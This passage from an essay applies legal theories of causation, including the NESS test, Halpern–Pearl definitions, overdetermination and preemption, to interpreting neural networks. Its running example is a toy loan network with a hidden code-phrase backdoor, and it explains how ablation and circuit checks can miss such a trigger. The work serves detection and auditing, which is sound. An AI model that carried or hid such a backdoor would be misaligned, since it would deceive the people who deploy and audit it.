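If the set *W* is empty, AC2 is just the but-for test. Otherwise, the variables in *W* are called the witness. Holding them at their actual values when *X* is changed prevents them from changing too and masking the effect of *X*.

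*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a different bank, which checks the credit of male applicants and rejects everyone else outright. Alice has bad credit, and the bank refuses her. If she had been a man, she would have failed the credit check, and if her credit had been good, the bank would still have refused her without checking it. Neither her gender nor her credit passes the but-for test. But Alice did not fail a credit check, because nobody ran one. If we hold that fact fixed and change her gender, she gets the loan. Her gender is therefore an actual cause of the refusal, and the fact we held fixed is the witness. No witness makes her credit an actual cause, since the bank rejects every woman whatever her score.

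In Case 3, by contrast, S and T are jointly the cause of the approval under the modified definition, and neither is a cause by itself. Setting S to 0 leaves the approval in place because T is still 1. Using T as a witness doesn't change this, since we may hold T only at its actual value, 1. The same is true of setting T to 0 with S as the witness. Only setting both to 0 produces a refusal.

Halpern and Pearl's 2005 version gives the same answer as the NESS test. Under it, we may hold other variables at values they did *not* actually have, provided that the outcome would still occur with *X* at its actual value, even if any of the other variables returned to their original values. In Case 3 we may set T to 0. The network then approves if S = 1 and refuses if S = 0, so S is a cause. The same argument with S and T swapped shows that T is also a cause.

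This more permissive approach also supports a measure of how much each cause mattered. Urbaniak and colleagues describe one by Hana Chockler and Halpern, which gives a cause a degree of responsibility of 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the number of other variables that must change from their actual values before the outcome depends on the cause. The record's responsibility is 1 in Case 1, while the record and the phrase each have a responsibility of 1/2 in Case 3.

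Wright and Puppe object to naming only the joint cause, because they think it illogical to say that a group caused a result while denying that any member of it did. They also warn that grouping conditions can bring in irrelevant ones, such as a pink ribbon, since removing the ribbon along with a real cause also changes the result. AC3 excludes the ribbon because the group would still qualify as a cause without it. The first objection is partly about terminology, since Halpern calls each member of a joint cause "part of a cause".

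The choice matters more as the number of contributors grows. If fifteen of the twenty-six mills were enough to ruin the land, twelve would have had to stop to prevent the harm. Under the modified definition, every set of twelve mills is a separate joint cause, and there are 9,657,700 such sets. The NESS test gives a list of twenty-six individual mills. But each joint cause shows how to reverse the outcome, which the NESS list does not. An auditor who learns that the code phrase was a NESS cause in Case 3 might expect deleting it to reverse the decision, but the network would approve the loan again.

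### Whether the two approaches are rivals

Some computer scientists have argued that the Halpern–Pearl definition is essentially a formal version of Wright's test. Wright disagrees. He told Sander Beckers that he is "fundamentally opposed to counterfactual analyses of causation", meaning analyses that depend on what would have happened if things had been different. He thinks a court should establish what did happen by finding a causal law whose conditions were all met.

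Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, agrees with Wright that NESS differs from Halpern and Pearl's definition but argues that Wright is wrong to reject their equations. Pearl treats an equation as a law that gives a variable's value for every combination of the others, which is close to what Wright means by a causal law. The equation E = A or B, for example, contains two laws, "if A then E" and "if B then E". Beckers can therefore define *X* = *x* as sufficient for E = *e* if E's equation gives *e* for every setting of the remaining variables, with the background conditions as they actually were. A NESS cause is a member of a set of actual values that is sufficient for the effect but would not be sufficient without that member.

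Beckers then combines the two approaches in his counterfactual NESS definition, under which a cause must pass the NESS test and also make a difference, in a weaker sense than the but-for test requires. Roughly, a cause makes a difference in this sense if a different value of the same variable would not have been a NESS cause of the same outcome. In Case 3, the good record and the code phrase both qualify as causes, because neither a bad record nor the absence of the phrase contributes to an approval.

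*A Causal Model Checker for Legal Cases* (Liepiņa, de Lima and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to apply the definitions to six legal scenarios. In the first, three employers exposed a man to asbestos, and any two of the exposures were enough to cause his cancer. Under the NESS test, each exposure was a cause, while under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition only pairs of exposures were. *From Cause-in-Fact to Legally Relevant Cause through Argumentation* (Pisano, Prakken and Sartor, 2026) applies a different formal system to the same facts and also finds that each exposure was a NESS cause and none was a but-for cause.

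Another scenario shows that the plainest version of NESS can count a mere correlate as a cause. Tobacco companies had suggested that a genetic predisposition might cause both smoking and lung cancer. In a model built on that assumption, smoking has no effect on cancer, but everyone who smokes has the predisposition and so gets cancer. Smoking passes the plainest test because it logically guarantees cancer, but it fails once the program intervenes on smoking and leaves the genes unchanged. An auditor could make the same mistake with a component that is active whenever the real cause is active but that no later layer uses, and could discover the mistake by ablating the component.

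Liepiņa and colleagues tried six definitions, counting variants, and none gave the intuitively right answer in every scenario. Under three of them, for example, shots fired at a man who was already dead counted as a cause of his death.

The asbestos model is based on a real English case, *Fairchild v Glenhaven*, but it assumes something the judges did not know. As West explains, the House of Lords relaxed the causation requirement because it could not tell which employer's asbestos had started the disease. The program's conclusions follow from its model, but somebody has to know the science to write the model. Someone investigating a neural network has less to guess because the weights supply the equations.

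### Circuits and abductive explanations

Researchers who study networks have their own kind of sufficient set. A circuit is a group of components, together with the connections between them, that is supposed to be enough for a particular behaviour. To test a circuit, they ablate everything outside it. Let *F*(*M*) be the performance of the whole model *M*, *F*(*C*) its performance with only the circuit *C* intact, and *K* any group of components in the circuit. The backslash below means "without". There are three usual checks:

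- **Faithfulness.** The circuit should do what the whole model does, so *F*(*C*) should be close to *F*(*M*).
- **Completeness.** Removing *K* should have the same effect on the circuit as on the whole model, so *F*(*C* \ *K*) should be close to *F*(*M* \ *K*) for every choice of *K*.
- **Minimality.** For each component *v* in the circuit, there should be some *K* such that removing *v* as well as *K* makes a clear difference compared with removing *K* alone.

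Suppose a researcher proposes route S as the whole circuit in Case 3. The network still approves with T ablated, so the circuit is faithful. Removing S from the circuit turns the approval into a refusal, so the circuit is also minimal. But it is not complete, because removing S from the full network leaves the approval in place through T, which the proposed circuit omits. A researcher who checked only faithfulness would correctly explain how the network *can* approve this applicant but would miss the backdoor.

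The larger circuit containing both routes passes all three checks. S counts as a needed part of it because removing S makes a difference once T is removed. Jane Stapleton, a tort scholar, has proposed a similar procedure as a legal test. The court imagines away other factors one by one until the result depends on the defendant's conduct, and then imagines that conduct away too. Wright accepts that this works for two simultaneous fatal gunshots, but objects that it cannot always reveal which of several competing processes produced the harm.

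Faithfulness and minimality roughly match the second and third requirements of the NESS test. None of the checks matches the first requirement, that every condition actually existed, so a circuit found by averaging over many prompts can include a component that was inactive on the prompt in dispute.

For input features, the counterpart of a sufficient set is an abductive explanation, a set of features whose actual values guarantee the decision whatever values the other features take, and which loses that guarantee if any feature is removed. Case 3 has two abductive explanations, {*s* = 1} and {*t* = 1}. If features vary independently, a feature is a NESS cause exactly when it belongs to at least one abductive explanation.

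Strobel and colleagues describe abductive explanations as the dual of actual causes. An abductive explanation is a set of features that would keep the decision in place, while an actual cause is a set that could be altered to change it. Case 3 has two abductive explanations of one feature each and a single actual cause made up of both features. Their own example has the opposite pattern. A bank's network rates an applicant as a high risk, and high expenses and negative cashflow are separate actual causes, but the only abductive explanation contains both. When the features are independent, this duality holds because overturning a decision requires breaking every set of features that guarantees it.

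### What "sufficient" means when the rest must be set to something

To test whether a set of components is sufficient, an investigator has to choose replacement values for everything outside it. In Case 3, the table fixes S at 1 and varies the treatment of T.

| Treatment of T | Score | Is S = 1 sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep its actual value, 1 | 4 | yes, but so is the empty set |
| Set it to zero | 1 | yes |
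| Set it to its average on a trusted set without the phrase | 1 | yes |
| Try every value that an input can produce, 0 and 1 | 1 or 4 | yes |
| Try every number | −2 when T = −1 | no |

The first treatment cannot identify any cause. If everything outside the set keeps doing what it actually did, the network produces its actual output no matter what the set contains, so no member is ever necessary for a set's sufficiency.

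Testing sufficiency against every possible number is too strict. No application can push T below zero, but an experimenter can, and a large enough negative value would cancel any good record. Beckers's definition requires sufficiency under every setting of the other variables, which is reasonable when each variable has only a few possible values, such as whether a fire reached a house. A neuron's activity can often take any value in a wide range, and if all of those values count, a sufficient set may have to include nearly the whole network.

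The fourth treatment is the most sensible in principle, but in a large model nobody can list the combinations of activity that real inputs produce. Trying each component's natural values separately doesn't solve this, because it can produce the unnatural combinations described earlier. Circuit researchers therefore tend to use a baseline such as zero or the mean. They show that the circuit is sufficient *with everything else at that baseline*, which is weaker than what a lawyer or a logician means by "sufficient".

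A baseline that seems sensible can still make the test meaningless. In the earlier population where 80% of applicants have good records, the network approves the loan even with both routes set to their averages. The empty set of circuits is therefore sufficient, and neither route can count as necessary. An investigator should check that the baseline alone does not produce the output before testing any circuit.

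### The cost of searching

Testing one component takes one extra run of the model, but testing sets of components can take far more. GPT-2-small has 144 attention heads, which means 144 single removals, 10,296 pairs and about 2 × 10⁴³ possible sets. The Halpern–Pearl definition adds more combinations because it requires a witness as well as a cause. Each variable can be part of the cause, part of the witness or free to follow its equation, so *n* variables give about 3ⁿ combinations, or roughly 5 × 10⁶⁸ for GPT-2-small's heads.

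Results in complexity theory suggest that no algorithm will remove this problem entirely. Under the modified definition, deciding whether a given set is an actual cause is DP-complete. It combines two hard tasks, finding a witness that works and ruling out every smaller set. All known methods for either task take exponential time in the worst case. The 2005 version is harder still, because an investigator who finds suitable values for the other variables must also check that the outcome survives when any of them return to normal. Confirming that a set of features is sufficient can also be hard, because it requires ruling out every combination of values for the remaining features that would change the decision.

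An investigator can find *one* minimal sufficient set by starting with all the components and discarding them one at a time, keeping a component only if the rest would be insufficient without it. This takes about as many checks as there are components. In Case 3, though, the result depends on the order. Trying to discard T first leaves the good record, while trying S first leaves the code phrase. Both are correct sufficient sets, but finding only the good record would wrongly reassure an auditor. Anyone looking for a backdoor needs all the minimal sets, or at least some reason to think that the search has not stopped too early.

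### Computing actual causes in 2026

Strobel and colleagues built an algorithm that finds every minimal actual cause of a network's prediction, for models small enough to search. The causes are true-or-false features of the input, and a separate causal model describes how the features affect one another. In their loan example, high income can lead to high expenses, and high expenses without a high income can lead to negative cashflow.

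The algorithm saves time by testing many possible witnesses at once. For each candidate cause, it starts with every other feature undecided between keeping its actual value and following its equation. It then calculates the lowest and highest outputs that the network could give across all those possibilities:

1. If the whole range leaves the prediction unchanged, no witness in the group can work, and the algorithm discards the group.
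2. If the whole range changes the prediction, the algorithm has found a witness.
3. If the range includes both results, the algorithm settles one undecided feature each way and repeats the calculation on the two smaller groups.

The algorithm finished every test with up to 28 features within the limit of three minutes per run. At 28 features, there are about 2.3 × 10¹³ combinations of cause and witness, and the median time was 34.5 seconds. A third of the runs timed out at 30 features, and all did at 34. Trying every combination worked only up to 20 features, where it took a median of 92 seconds, compared with 5.8 for the algorithm. When it considered only causes of up to eight features, the algorithm solved some problems with 56 features, but this cap would have missed about 40% of the causes that an unrestricted search found.

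In 68.7% of the 115 completed runs, the prediction had more than one minimal cause, so a tool that reports a single cause will often leave others out. In another 18.3%, it had none, which can happen when no change moves the output by more than the amount the tests require.

Strobel and colleagues also studied a network that selects American households on food assistance for benefit checks. Ignoring the links between features means considering combinations that the causal model rules out, which is the problem of impossible settings described earlier. When they ignored these links, the median number of causes rose from 23 to 50, and 14.9% of the reported causes were spurious under the model.

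With ten features, the algorithm's running time barely changed between 96 and 8,160 hidden neurons. That is encouraging for finding which features caused a decision, but it doesn't carry over to finding which components did, because the neurons or attention heads would then be the variables, and the search slows as the number of variables grows. For the loan network, the algorithm could establish that the code phrase was part of the cause, but tracing the phrase's influence through a large model would be a much bigger search.

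Urbaniak and colleagues give up exact answers so they can handle larger models. The Halpern–Pearl definition requires only that at least one witness reveal the effect of a cause. They sample many possible causes and witnesses at random and average the results, which gives each candidate cause a score rather than a yes or no. They prove that, under certain conditions, a candidate's true score is above zero exactly when it is an actual cause. In Alice's case, their method correctly ranks her gender above her credit, but the order reverses if they leave out the witnesses. They have also applied the method to a property valuation model trained on millions of data points.

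The method needs a causal model from which the investigator can sample, and random sampling can miss a witness that matters. This is a particular concern with a hidden trigger, because its influence might show up only when several specific components are held fixed together. Urbaniak and colleagues accept that, in the worst case, finding such a rare combination by sampling can take as much computation as checking every possibility.

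## Overdetermination, when an output has more causes than it needed

American law students learn about merging fires from *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway Co.* (1920). Sparks from a railway engine started a fire that joined another of unknown origin, and the combined fire burned the plaintiff's property. Kohn's *COVID-19 and the Problem of Multiple Sufficient Causes* explains that the but-for test fails here because the other fire would have done all the damage by itself, so the railway's fire was not necessary. The Minnesota court still held the railway liable for the full loss. Wisconsin's highest court reached the same result about another railway fire in *Kingston v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway Co.* (1927).

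These are cases of overdetermination, in which several causes operate together and the effect would still have occurred if any one of them had been absent. Case 3 of the loan network, with both a good record and the code phrase, is another.

Section 27 of the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) deals with the fires. If several acts occur, and each would have been a but-for cause of the harm at the same time without the others, then each is a factual cause. In the Institute's illustration, two campers independently fail to put out their campfires. The fires escape, join and destroy a hunting lodge that either fire would have destroyed alone, and each camper's negligence is a cause. In *Doull*, the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court told trial judges to use this illustration when instructing jurors in such cases.

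The court reasoned that a defendant whose act could have caused the harm by itself should not escape liability because there happened to be a second fire. That reason is about fairness and doesn't help an auditor of a neural network. But there is also a logical reason, familiar from Case 3. If each fire were excused because of the other, the lodge's destruction would have no cause.

Section 27 also translates directly into an experiment, which takes three reruns of Case 3:

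1. With T removed, the score is 1 and the network approves.
2. With S removed, the score is 1 and the network approves.
3. With both removed, the score is −2 and the network refuses.

The first and third runs show that S would have been a but-for cause if T had been absent, and the second and third show the same for T if S had been absent. Two approvals followed by a refusal indicate that a pair of routes overdetermines the output, but it is hard to know which pair to test.

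### The substantial factor test

For most of the twentieth century, American courts handled the two fires by asking whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. Under the Restatement (Second), if two forces were actively operating, one of them because of the defendant's negligence, and each was enough to bring about the harm, a jury could find that the negligence was a substantial factor. Robertson (2009), in *Causation in the Restatement (Third) of Torts*, reads this as requiring that the defendant's conduct and the competing cause each be enough without the other, and that the two be of roughly similar size.

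Robertson thinks the test is useful when courts keep to those limits, and gives the example of Sanders, a Florida policeman who was wearing a supposedly bulletproof vest when two bullets hit him a split second apart. One struck his abdomen, which the vest did not cover, and the other went through the vest into his chest. An expert testified that both wounds were fatal. The trial judge ruled for the vest's supplier because Sanders would have died from the abdominal wound anyway. The appeal court rejected that reasoning and applied a version of the substantial factor test, but still found for the supplier on legal causation, a conclusion Robertson calls implausible.

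The first two Restatements used "substantial factor" as the general name for causation in negligence cases, but still required but-for causation except in cases like the two fires. Many courts ignored that limit and used the phrase whenever a case had several possible causes. The Massachusetts court dropped it from most cases partly because it let jurors skip the causal question, but the wording could also be too strict. The state's model instruction told jurors that the negligence had to be "a material and important ingredient" in the harm, so they could have excused a defendant whose lapse was necessary for the injury but seemed too small to be important. Some states have kept the test. Bloomberg Law's *Putting the 'but for' Back into Concurrent Causation* describes its use in New Jersey as varied and confusing.

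The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a more basic objection, that the substantial factor test handles the two fires only because it is so vague. It lets jurors follow their intuitions, and nearly everyone's intuition is that both fires burned the house. That might be tolerable in a courtroom, but an auditor has no comparable intuition about whether an attention head was a substantial factor in producing a word, so the test would give no guidance.

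### Describing the effect more finely

Another response, taken by the commentary to the Model Penal Code, a model criminal statute, keeps the but-for test but describes the outcome more precisely. A court asks whether, without the defendant's fire, the house would have burned down exactly where, when and how it did. Two fires probably burn a house somewhat differently from one, so each fire may be necessary for the precise way this house was destroyed.

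In Case 3 the finer description seems to work well. Removing either S or T alone lowers the score from 4 to 1, so both routes are but-for causes of the network approving the application *with a score of 4*.

The trouble is that the fine description counts too many other things as causes as well. Suppose the network contains one more component, which adds 0.01 to the score if the applicant typed in capital letters. An applicant who did so in Case 3 gets 4.01, and removing the component lowers this to 4. On the fine description, the capital letters are a cause of the result. Yet this component cannot change the decision for any application, since without it the possible scores are −2, 1 and 4, none of which is within 0.01 of zero. In a large model, altering almost any active component changes the output in some decimal place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same complaint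 about the legal version, that if the description is fine enough to deal with every counterexample, everything seems to become a cause of everything else.

Researchers usually avoid this by ignoring effects below some chosen size. A cutoff of 0.5 would keep S and T and exclude the capital letters. But it would also exclude a hundred components that each added 0.04, even if together they supplied the 4 points that produced an approval. Mueller also points out that sorting components by a cutoff brings back a yes-or-no notion of cause, with the problems that finer measurement was supposed to avoid.

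There are also networks in which the finer description does not help at all. Consider a version of the loan network with an extra unit, which computes 3 − 3S − 3T and replaces anything negative with zero:

R = max(0, 3 − 3S − 3T), score = 1 − R

An application with neither a good record nor the phrase makes R equal to 3, so its score is −2. With one of the two, R is 0 and the score is 1. With both, the sum inside the brackets is −3, which the unit replaces with 0, so the score is again 1. This network makes the same four decisions as the original. But in Case 3, removing either route alone now leaves the score at exactly 1, so even the most precise description of the output shows no dependence on either route.

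Removing a route does make a difference one step earlier, where it changes the sum in the brackets from −3 to 0. An investigator would find both routes by measuring the input to that unit, but neither by measuring only the score. This is a good reason to measure the effects of an ablation at several points inside the network. Such a measurement shows only that a route affected the unit, so section 27 or the NESS test is still needed to decide whether the route helped to cause the approval.

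### Many small contributions

In the two fires and in Case 3, each cause was enough by itself. Large networks are more often like the creek in *Warren v. Parkhurst*, where no single contribution was enough or needed. The leading modern case on that pattern, the UK Supreme Court's *The Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others* (2021), concerns insurance rather than tort. Businesses had policies covering losses resulting from any occurrence of a notifiable disease within a set distance of their premises, typically 25 miles. The government responded to COVID-19 with national restrictions. The insurers argued that the government would have imposed the same restrictions without the handful of cases near any particular shop, so those cases had not caused the shop's losses.

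The judges rejected this argument. They held that every case in the country was an equally effective cause of the government's measures, because the government had acted on information about all of them. A shop needed to show only that at least one case had occurred inside its radius by the time of the measure. The judges compared this to twenty people pushing a bus over a cliff when thirteen or fourteen would have been enough. No single person's push was necessary or sufficient, but it is natural to call each one a cause of the bus's destruction.

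The insurers also argued for weighing the cases inside the radius against those outside. Nearly all cases were outside, so on this view the outside cases were the real cause. The court found this unworkable and unreasonable. If the reasoning in *Arch* carries over, a small share does not stop a contribution from being a cause, so an auditor could not rule out a backdoor merely because its share of an output was small compared with the combined contribution of the sanctioned components.

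A second invented network helps show how small a contribution can be and still count as a cause. Five routes each add 1 to a total and a sixth adds 0.1, which makes 5.1. The network approves if the total is above a threshold.

If the bar is 2.5, any three of the larger routes are enough. Two of them plus the sixth route reach only 2.1, so the sixth is never a necessary element of a sufficient set and is not a NESS cause. If the bar is 3.05, three larger routes reach only 3, and the sixth brings them to 3.1. The sixth is then necessary to the sufficiency of that set, so it is a NESS cause. Its status changes even though it writes 0.1 in both cases and the network would have approved without it at either bar.

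Robertson criticises section 27 with a similar example. Eight people independently lean on a parked car, and it rolls off a mountain. Seven of them each supply 33% of the force needed, and Harriet supplies 1%. Three of the others supply only 99% together, so adding Harriet makes a sufficient set. Under the official comment to section 27, an act is a cause if it is necessary to at least one sufficient set, so Harriet is a cause. Robertson thinks no ordinary person would say that she did any harm.

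In another version, from a draft of the Restatement, the seven stronger people each supply 25% and Harriet supplies 2.5%. Four of the others are exactly enough without her, and three of them with her reach only 77.5%. She can complete a set only if we count part of a fourth person's push and ignore the rest. The Restatement's drafters were willing to do this, but Robertson objects that it has little to do with the ordinary exercise of taking the world as it was and removing the wrongful conduct. Wright accepts counting part of a contribution in this way, and Puppe rejects it. With the bar at 2.5, it would make even the sixth route a cause, since two larger routes and 0.45 of a third reach 2.45, and the sixth route's 0.1 takes the total past the bar.

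The choice between these views probably matters less in a large model than in the small one. In the small model, the sixth route is a NESS cause for only about 12% of bar heights between 0 and 5.1, because the bar must be just above what some group of larger routes can reach. A large model has thousands of contributors of different sizes, which form so many possible groups that one will nearly always fall just short of the bar. Almost every component that pushed towards the output will then be a NESS cause, whether or not we allow partial contributions.

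### When a contribution is too small to matter

In American law, under section 36 of the Restatement (Third), harm is outside the scope of a defendant's liability if their negligent conduct made only a trivial contribution to a set of causes under section 27. Harriet remains a factual cause of the car's destruction, but she does not have to pay for it.

Robertson thinks this puts the exclusion in the wrong place. Scope of liability is supposed to be a judgement about policy, but the courts in the best-known cases said that the defendant had not caused the harm, not that they were making policy. In 1918, for example, an Ohio court found that a defendant's conduct "had nothing to do with the damage". Robertson would go back to the three requirements of the older test, under which neither Harriet nor any of the twenty-six mill owners in *Warren v. Parkhurst* was a cause. The *Warren* court held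 the mill owners liable by treating them as if they had acted together, since each knew that the others were also fouling the creek. That solution doesn't work for a network, because its components have no knowledge or agreement from which to infer a joint plan.

The six-route network supports the Restatement's view. With the bar at 3.05, any four of the six routes are enough and no three are. The sixth route is therefore interchangeable with any of the others for the decision, even though each of them writes ten times as much. There is no logical ground for calling a larger route a cause of the approval but not the sixth. We can still choose to ignore the sixth because 0.1 is a small part of 5.1, but that is a decision about what is worth reporting.

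Which contributions are worth reporting depends on the purpose of the investigation. In *Arch*, a single infection among all those in the country was about as trivial as a contribution can be, but the insurers had promised to cover losses from *any* occurrence of the disease within the radius. Similarly, if a bank forbids any use of a code phrase, even a slight influence from the phrase breaks the rule. An engineer who wants to know the main reasons for an approval can follow section 36 and leave out the small ones. In either case, the investigator should choose the cutoff before seeing which components fall below it.

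Courts sometimes also need to compare nontrivial causes when dividing damages among several defendants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they consider the strength of each defendant's causal connection to the harm alongside how much each was at fault. Courts are inconsistent about small causes that operate beside a large one. Suppose one attacker stabs a victim mortally, another inflicts a lesser wound, and the victim bleeds to death. The lesser wound contributed to the blood loss but was neither necessary nor sufficient for the death. The law always holds the first attacker liable for the death, but only sometimes the second.

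Several researchers have tried to put numbers on causal strength. Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues (2017), in *What caused what?*, developed a measure for single events in systems such as neural networks, borrowing tools from a theory of consciousness. One of its building blocks is an average. To find how far a component's state *x* constrains an output *y*, they hold the component at *x* and let the components outside it take each of their possible joint states *w*, with equal weight:

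π(*y* | *x*) = (1/*N*) Σ *p*(*y* | do(*x*, *w*))

Here *N* is the number of those joint states, and "do" marks values set by intervention. Comparing this average with the average when *x* also varies gives a rough idea of how much the component's state mattered.

The table shows that comparison for the six-route network, where each route is either on or off. It also gives each route's share of the total and its degree of responsibility under Chockler and Halpern's formula, 1/(*k* + 1).

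| | Larger route, bar at 2.5 | Sixth route, bar at 2.5 | Larger route, bar at 3.05 | Sixth route, bar at 3.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the total | 19.6% | 2.0% | 19.6% | 2.0% |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Approval rate when the route varies, then when it is on | 50%, 69% | 50%, 50% | 34%, 50% | 34%, 50% |

The share of the total doesn't depend on the bar for approval, so it can't show that the sixth route is irrelevant to one decision and as useful as any other route to the other. The remaining two measures depend only on which combinations of routes produce an approval, so a route that writes 0.1 can score the same as one that writes 1. Neither approach is wrong, but a report that component X was "20% responsible" for an output means little until the investigator explains which measure was used.

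The average is also of limited use for investigating a particular output, because it is taken over the other route's possible states and leaves out what that route actually did. In the original loan network, a good record raises the approval rate from 75% to 100%. These figures are the same for Case 1, where the record was the only reason for the approval, and for Case 3, where the code phrase was also a reason. Equal weights also treat the phrase as present half the time, even if only one applicant in ten thousand uses it. Albantakis and colleagues chose equal weights so that the result would reflect the component itself rather than how often its surroundings take each state.

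### Redundant causes in real networks

The Massachusetts court called overdetermination exceedingly rare in litigation. Mueller argued in 2024 that neural networks are different because many neurons in a single layer act at once, and some of them are likely to have similar effects. Engineers can often delete a large part of a trained network, or train a smaller one to imitate it, without losing much performance, which suggests that many components are redundant.

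Mueller gives the example of a question-answering model in which one neuron responds to geographical terms, another responds to political terms, and both feed a third that promotes the names of countries. On a narrow set of questions, either of the first two alone may bring the third close to its maximum activation. Ablating one then makes little difference, and a researcher who tests components one at a time could conclude that neither matters. The loan network with the extra unit R is an extreme case.

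Backup components, which take over when others are removed, cause a related problem but are easier to find. A single ablation identifies the active component, and a researcher who keeps it switched off can look for whatever has replaced it. When an output has two simultaneous causes, ablating one at a time identifies neither, so the researcher doesn't know where to start looking.

Mueller's main suggestion is to patch in both directions, injecting activity as well as removing it. In an application with neither a good record nor the phrase, switching on either S or T alone produces an approval. The researcher now has two candidates and can go back to Case 3, see that both were active, and carry out the three reruns.

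Removal and injection each detect causes that the other misses. The loan network computes an OR, since it approves if either route is active. Injection detects each route because switching on one by itself produces an approval, but removing one while the other is active changes nothing. If the bank changed the formula to 3S + 3T − 5, the network would compute an AND, approving only if both routes were active. Removing either route would then turn an approval into a refusal, while switching on one by itself would have no effect. Testing every component both ways takes about two runs per component, far fewer than searching through sets.

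Even together, the two tests can miss every cause. In the six-route network with the bar at 2.5, removing one route from an approved application leaves a total of at least 4.1, so the network still approves. Switching on one route where all were off gives a total of at most 1, so the network still refuses. An investigator who looked only at decisions would find no causes. In this case, the investigator can look at the total instead, which changes by 1 whenever a larger route goes on or off. This finer description of the effect is a poor definition of a cause, but it helps find candidates.

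That may be enough in many real cases. Mueller acknowledged that nobody had yet demonstrated true simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, although others had shown it was possible. When several components promote the same output, their effects usually add up, as in the original loan network, and each makes a measurable difference to the score. It was unclear when effects would overlap so completely that single ablations missed them.

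An example from the following year shows parallel routes in a language model, though they aren't necessarily redundant. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". Their map of the computation showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". It also showed a more direct connection from Dallas to "Austin" that bypassed Texas. When they replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

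So the route through the state affected the answer, and the shortcut was too weak to preserve "Austin" against the change. But replacing Texas with California also pushes the model towards "Sacramento", and the shortcut might have been enough if the Texas features had only been silenced. To establish overdetermination, a researcher would need the same three results as in Case 3: "Austin" survives the loss of the state route alone, survives the loss of the shortcut alone, and disappears when both are lost.

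Two parallel routes can also both be needed to produce an output. When the same model added 36 and 59, Lindsey and colleagues found one pathway that estimated the size of the sum and another that worked out its last digit. Neither was enough on its own to produce the answer, 95, so the pathways are much closer to an AND than to a pair of merging fires. A map that shows two routes to an output is therefore a reason to test for overdetermination, but does not establish it.

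### A wrongful cause beside an innocent one

In Case 3, the bank accepts the good record as a reason for approval but rejects the code phrase. The two campers' fires don't differ in this way. The closest legal parallel to Case 3 is a wrongful act that coincides with an innocent event, such as a railway's fire that merges with one started by lightning.

Section 27 treats causation the same way whether or not the other fire was innocent, but American lawyers have not settled what the railway should pay. Sebok, in *Damages*, a symposium talk from March 2023, described a draft on remedies in which the American Law Institute took no position. The principle that wrongdoers should repair the harm they cause conflicted with the principle that damages should not leave victims better off than they would have been without the wrong, since lightning would have burned the property anyway. Robertson, who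 wanted to keep full liability, conceded that it is hard to reconcile with other rules. For example, someone who shoots a parachutist whose parachutes have all failed, seconds before he hits the ground, may owe nothing for the death because he was about to die anyway.

In Kohn's example, Ellen, who has asthma, catches COVID-19 at lunch with two infected colleagues and dies. One colleague didn't know about their own infection, and the other knew and came anyway. Exposure to either was probably enough. If an innocent second cause rules out damages, the colleague who knew pays nothing because the other was also there.

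The bank needs to know whether to rely on the approval. A defendant in the position of the code phrase would argue that the loan would have been approved anyway. Under section 27, that argument does not defeat causation, but the fact it relies on is the most useful one in Case 3 for the bank. With route T switched off, the network still approves, so the good record was enough on the bank's own terms. The bank can let the loan stand even though the phrase was one of the causes of the approval, unless it would rather not lend to somebody who tried to use a backdoor. However, the network would have approved the same applicant with a bad record, so no finding about what caused this approval makes the network safe to use on the next application.

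## Preemption, when one mechanism cuts off another

Preemption occurs when one sufficient cause produces an effect and stops another from doing so. For example, if one fire burns a house down and a second reaches the ashes an hour later, only the first destroyed the house. The but-for test fails here, as it does for merged fires, because the second fire would have destroyed the house if the first had never started. But merged fires are both causes of the loss, while here only the first fire is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anglo-American law imposes liability for the preempting cause and none for the preempted one.

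Wright gives an example in which the second process starts but never finishes. Bob puts deadly poison in Mary's tea, which she is certain to drink within minutes. Before she does, Dave shoots her dead. Only Dave killed Mary, because the poison never entered her body.

Courts can usually settle such cases by asking which process finished first. The first fire to reach a house leaves nothing for the second to burn, and witnesses can often say when a fire arrived, even if nobody knows what would have happened without it. The order in which the wrongdoers acted matters less. In another of Wright's examples, one enemy poisons a desert traveller's water, and a second enemy, who doesn't know about the poison, empties the keg. The second enemy caused the death, even though the poisoner acted first, because the traveller died of thirst.

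Some defenders of the but-for test try to save it by adding the time of death to the description of the harm. They argue that without Dave's shot, Mary would not have died at that exact moment. Wright and Puppe reply that a preempted process might have killed at the same moment or sooner. If the tea would have killed Mary at the same instant the shot did, the time of her death would not have depended on Dave, even though his shot killed her.

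### A death that was coming anyway

Courts sometimes consider the preempted process when calculating damages. In *Dillon v. Twin State Gas & Electric Co.* (1932), a 14-year-old boy lost his balance on a bridge, grabbed an electric company's wire to save himself and died from the shock. Without the current, he might have fallen to his death or been seriously injured. New Hampshire's highest court let the claim go to a jury but made damages for the loss of his life depend on what would otherwise have happened to him. If the fall would have killed him, the company had deprived him of almost nothing and would owe only for any conscious suffering from the shock. If the fall would have disabled him, the company would owe damages based on what he could have earned with the disability.

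The current killed the boy under either finding. The court said his prospects mattered to both liability and damages, but the reasoning is easier to follow if we separate the cause of death from the value of what he lost.

Under the "no worse off" limitation, a defendant who caused an injury can escape liability if something for which nobody was responsible would almost certainly have caused it anyway. Wright argues in *Causation (Contribution) and the "No Worse Off" Limitation on Liability* that courts often apply this limitation without acknowledging it, because they confuse it with the but-for test.

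### Case 4 and its mirror

In Case 4 of the loan network, the applicant has a good record and the application contains the code phrase, as in Case 3. The score is still 3S + 3T − 2, but route T now silences route S:

T = *t*, S = *s* × (1 − T)

With *s* = *t* = 1, T is 1 and S is 0, so the score is 1 and the network approves. Deleting the phrase sets T to 0, which lets S rise to 1, so the score is still 1. Replacing the good record with a bad one also leaves the score at 1, because S was already 0. Neither the record nor the phrase passes the but-for test.

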